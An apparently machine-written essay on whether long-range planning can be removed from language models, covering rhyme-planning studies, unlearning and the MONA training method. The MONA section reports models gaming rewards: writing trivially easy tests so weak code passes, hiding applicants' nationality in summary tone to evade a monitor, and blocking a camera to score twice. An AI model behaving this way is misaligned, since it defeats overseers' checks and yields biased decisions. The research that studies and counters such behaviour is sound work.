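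Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested whether 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters plan rhymes in advance. They added the average difference in activity between lines with two different rhymes at a single token near the end of the first line. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as reliably as the model normally rhymed. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. For example, a line from a Gemma model that had ended with "joy singing" now ended in "golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal and present even in small models.

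Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a narrower conclusion by testing where information about a rhyme has to be for a model to use it. In large models from all three families they studied, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. But replacing that activity had almost no effect on the rhyme in any model except Gemma-3-27B. The other models continued to rely on the last word of the first line instead of anything stored at the break. In Gemma, five attention heads copied the rhyme information to the line break and accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect.

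In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a stricter definition, counting an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model to write a particular later word and also shapes the preceding words to fit that word. One of their tests was the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". Switching off the features for "accountant" made the correct article less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had chosen the wrong article. In couplets, however, steering changed the rhyme without making the preceding words fit it any better, even in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

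The disagreement is partly about what to call planning. Maar and colleagues could often change the rhyme by editing the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui's evidence suggests that this edit may only change what the model refers back to. Maar and colleagues have other evidence for planning, though. Even after the first line was removed, the models' unedited lines led to the intended rhyme more often than chance.

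Hanna and Ameisen found no general planning circuit, which is their most important result for removal. The features for "accountant" represented accountants whether or not the model was planning to mention one, so deleting them would damage everything the model writes about the profession. Models also acquired planning piecemeal, so the same model could prepare for a noun but fail to prepare for a rhyme. A developer could perhaps remove one planning mechanism without harming the others, but would have to find a great many of them to remove planning entirely.

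The plans a model makes when rhyming cover only a few words. An agent on a month-long project can write its plan down and reread it, so it may not need to hold much of the plan in its internal activity. Deleting every rhyme-planning circuit would probably not affect its written plans.

### Withholding the training

Bush and colleagues studied a Sokoban network that learned to plan from 250 million moves and the resulting rewards. Its training included no documents, so filtering documents would have removed nothing. If language models learn long-range planning in a similar way, a developer who wants to prevent it would have to withhold some of the training itself.

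*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, describes a way to do part of this. It addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The cases that are hardest to detect spread over several steps, because each step may look harmless to the overseer.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system in state $s_i$ to choose the action $a_i$ that maximises

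$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The sum gives an action credit for whatever it makes possible later. MONA removes the sum and trains the system to maximise

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer must judge this without seeing the outcome, so the system can learn to prepare for the future only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

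Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In one, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then programs that passed them but failed proper tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

In another setting, the model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only the summaries. The researchers arranged the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality and were about as accurate as they could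 be without that information.

In the remaining setting, a small grid game, a camera was supposed to end play after one box went into a hole. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box so that it could score twice, but the MONA agent did not.

The main drawback of MONA is that the system cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move AlphaGo made in 2016 that experts at first took for a blunder. MONA would have made that move difficult or impossible to learn. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm.

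MONA also depends on overseers who judge plans in advance. When the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading each summary, the hidden references to nationality came back. The method does not prevent cheating within a single step. A developer can relax it by counting rewards a few steps ahead during training. In the grid game, looking further ahead compensated for poor approval judgements, but looking too far ahead led the agent to block the camera again.

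MONA falls well short of removing planning, and its designers did not intend it to do so. They include the approval term to produce far-sighted behaviour. They note that a system trained one step at a time can still act over long periods, much as a model trained to predict the next token can write a coherent paragraph. MONA removes the reward for certain plans, not the ability to make them. A developer could also leave out the approval term, but the model would keep any planning ability from pretraining.

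### What reinforcement learning adds

Withholding reinforcement learning would prevent long-range planning only if this training creates the ability rather than drawing out one the model already has. The Sokoban network shows that reinforcement learning can create planning where there was none. Language models, however, are pretrained first. Maar and colleagues found signs of rhyme planning in models that had only been pretrained, so at least some short-range planning comes from predicting text.

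Much of what Gemini learned in the programming experiment with MONA was presumably how to use skills it already had. It had already received so much training in coding that the researchers told it to be a bad programmer, so that reinforcement learning would have something to improve.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest why reinforcement learning might also add new planning ability. In pretraining, a model always continues from the real text, even if its last prediction was wrong. For example, a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still sees the correct "an" before it. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so it has more to gain from planning. They did not test this hypothesis.

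The results on long tasks partly support it. DeepSeek-V3 could not execute even four steps without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, executed more than 100. Part of that gain comes from writing out the steps, since asking ordinary models to do so also helped. But asking did not stop self-conditioning, whereas the Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning did not show it. Sinha and colleagues caution that this may be because those models do not have access to their earlier reasoning when they start a new turn.

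A model without this training would most likely be worse at long tasks but still able to plan. It would also have many of the component skills, and in the parity experiments, component skills made the composite task learnable. Someone with access to the weights might then be able to add long-range planning with much less training than the developer left out.

A more radical approach is to build a system that does not act. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions, with estimates of its uncertainty, but pursue no goals. In Carlsmith's terms, this would remove the disposition to let plans govern behaviour, but not necessarily the skill of planning. If the system can identify which steps are most likely to produce a given result, somebody can write a short program that repeatedly queries it and carries out the answers. The design may still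 be safer, since a person has to decide to add that program and other people can try to prevent it.

### Forgetting a subject and keeping the reasoning

Research on unlearning in reasoning models has the reverse aim of removing knowledge of a subject while keeping the general ability to reason. These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so a fact removed from the answer can still appear in the reasoning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) therefore aims to remove it from both while preserving reasoning skill. *REDaCT* (2026) has the same goal, and each example in its forget and retain sets contains a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer.

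Removing domain knowledge while preserving reasoning skills is plausible because the forget set and the retain set can cover different subjects but share methods of reasoning. If the forget set is about viruses and the retain set is about everything else, both contain steps such as dividing a problem into parts or checking a result. Training on the retain set should help preserve those steps.

To remove planning, a developer would need a forget set and a retain set that cover the same subjects, with planning only in the forget set. These would be hard to build because good reasoning about almost any difficult question includes deciding what to work out first. A retain set without planning would therefore consist mostly of easy questions, and a model trained on it might keep its knowledge but lose the ability to apply it to hard ones.

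A developer could instead put long plans in the forget set and short ones in the retain set. This could work if the model uses different parts for long and short plans, but the evidence from game-playing networks is mixed. The Sokoban network has separate channels for moves in the near and distant future, and the long-term channels predict moves more than ten steps away. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second crossing until the first is over. But Cruz found that Leela uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances. A language model that planned like Leela would have no separate part for long plans, so removing them would also damage short ones.
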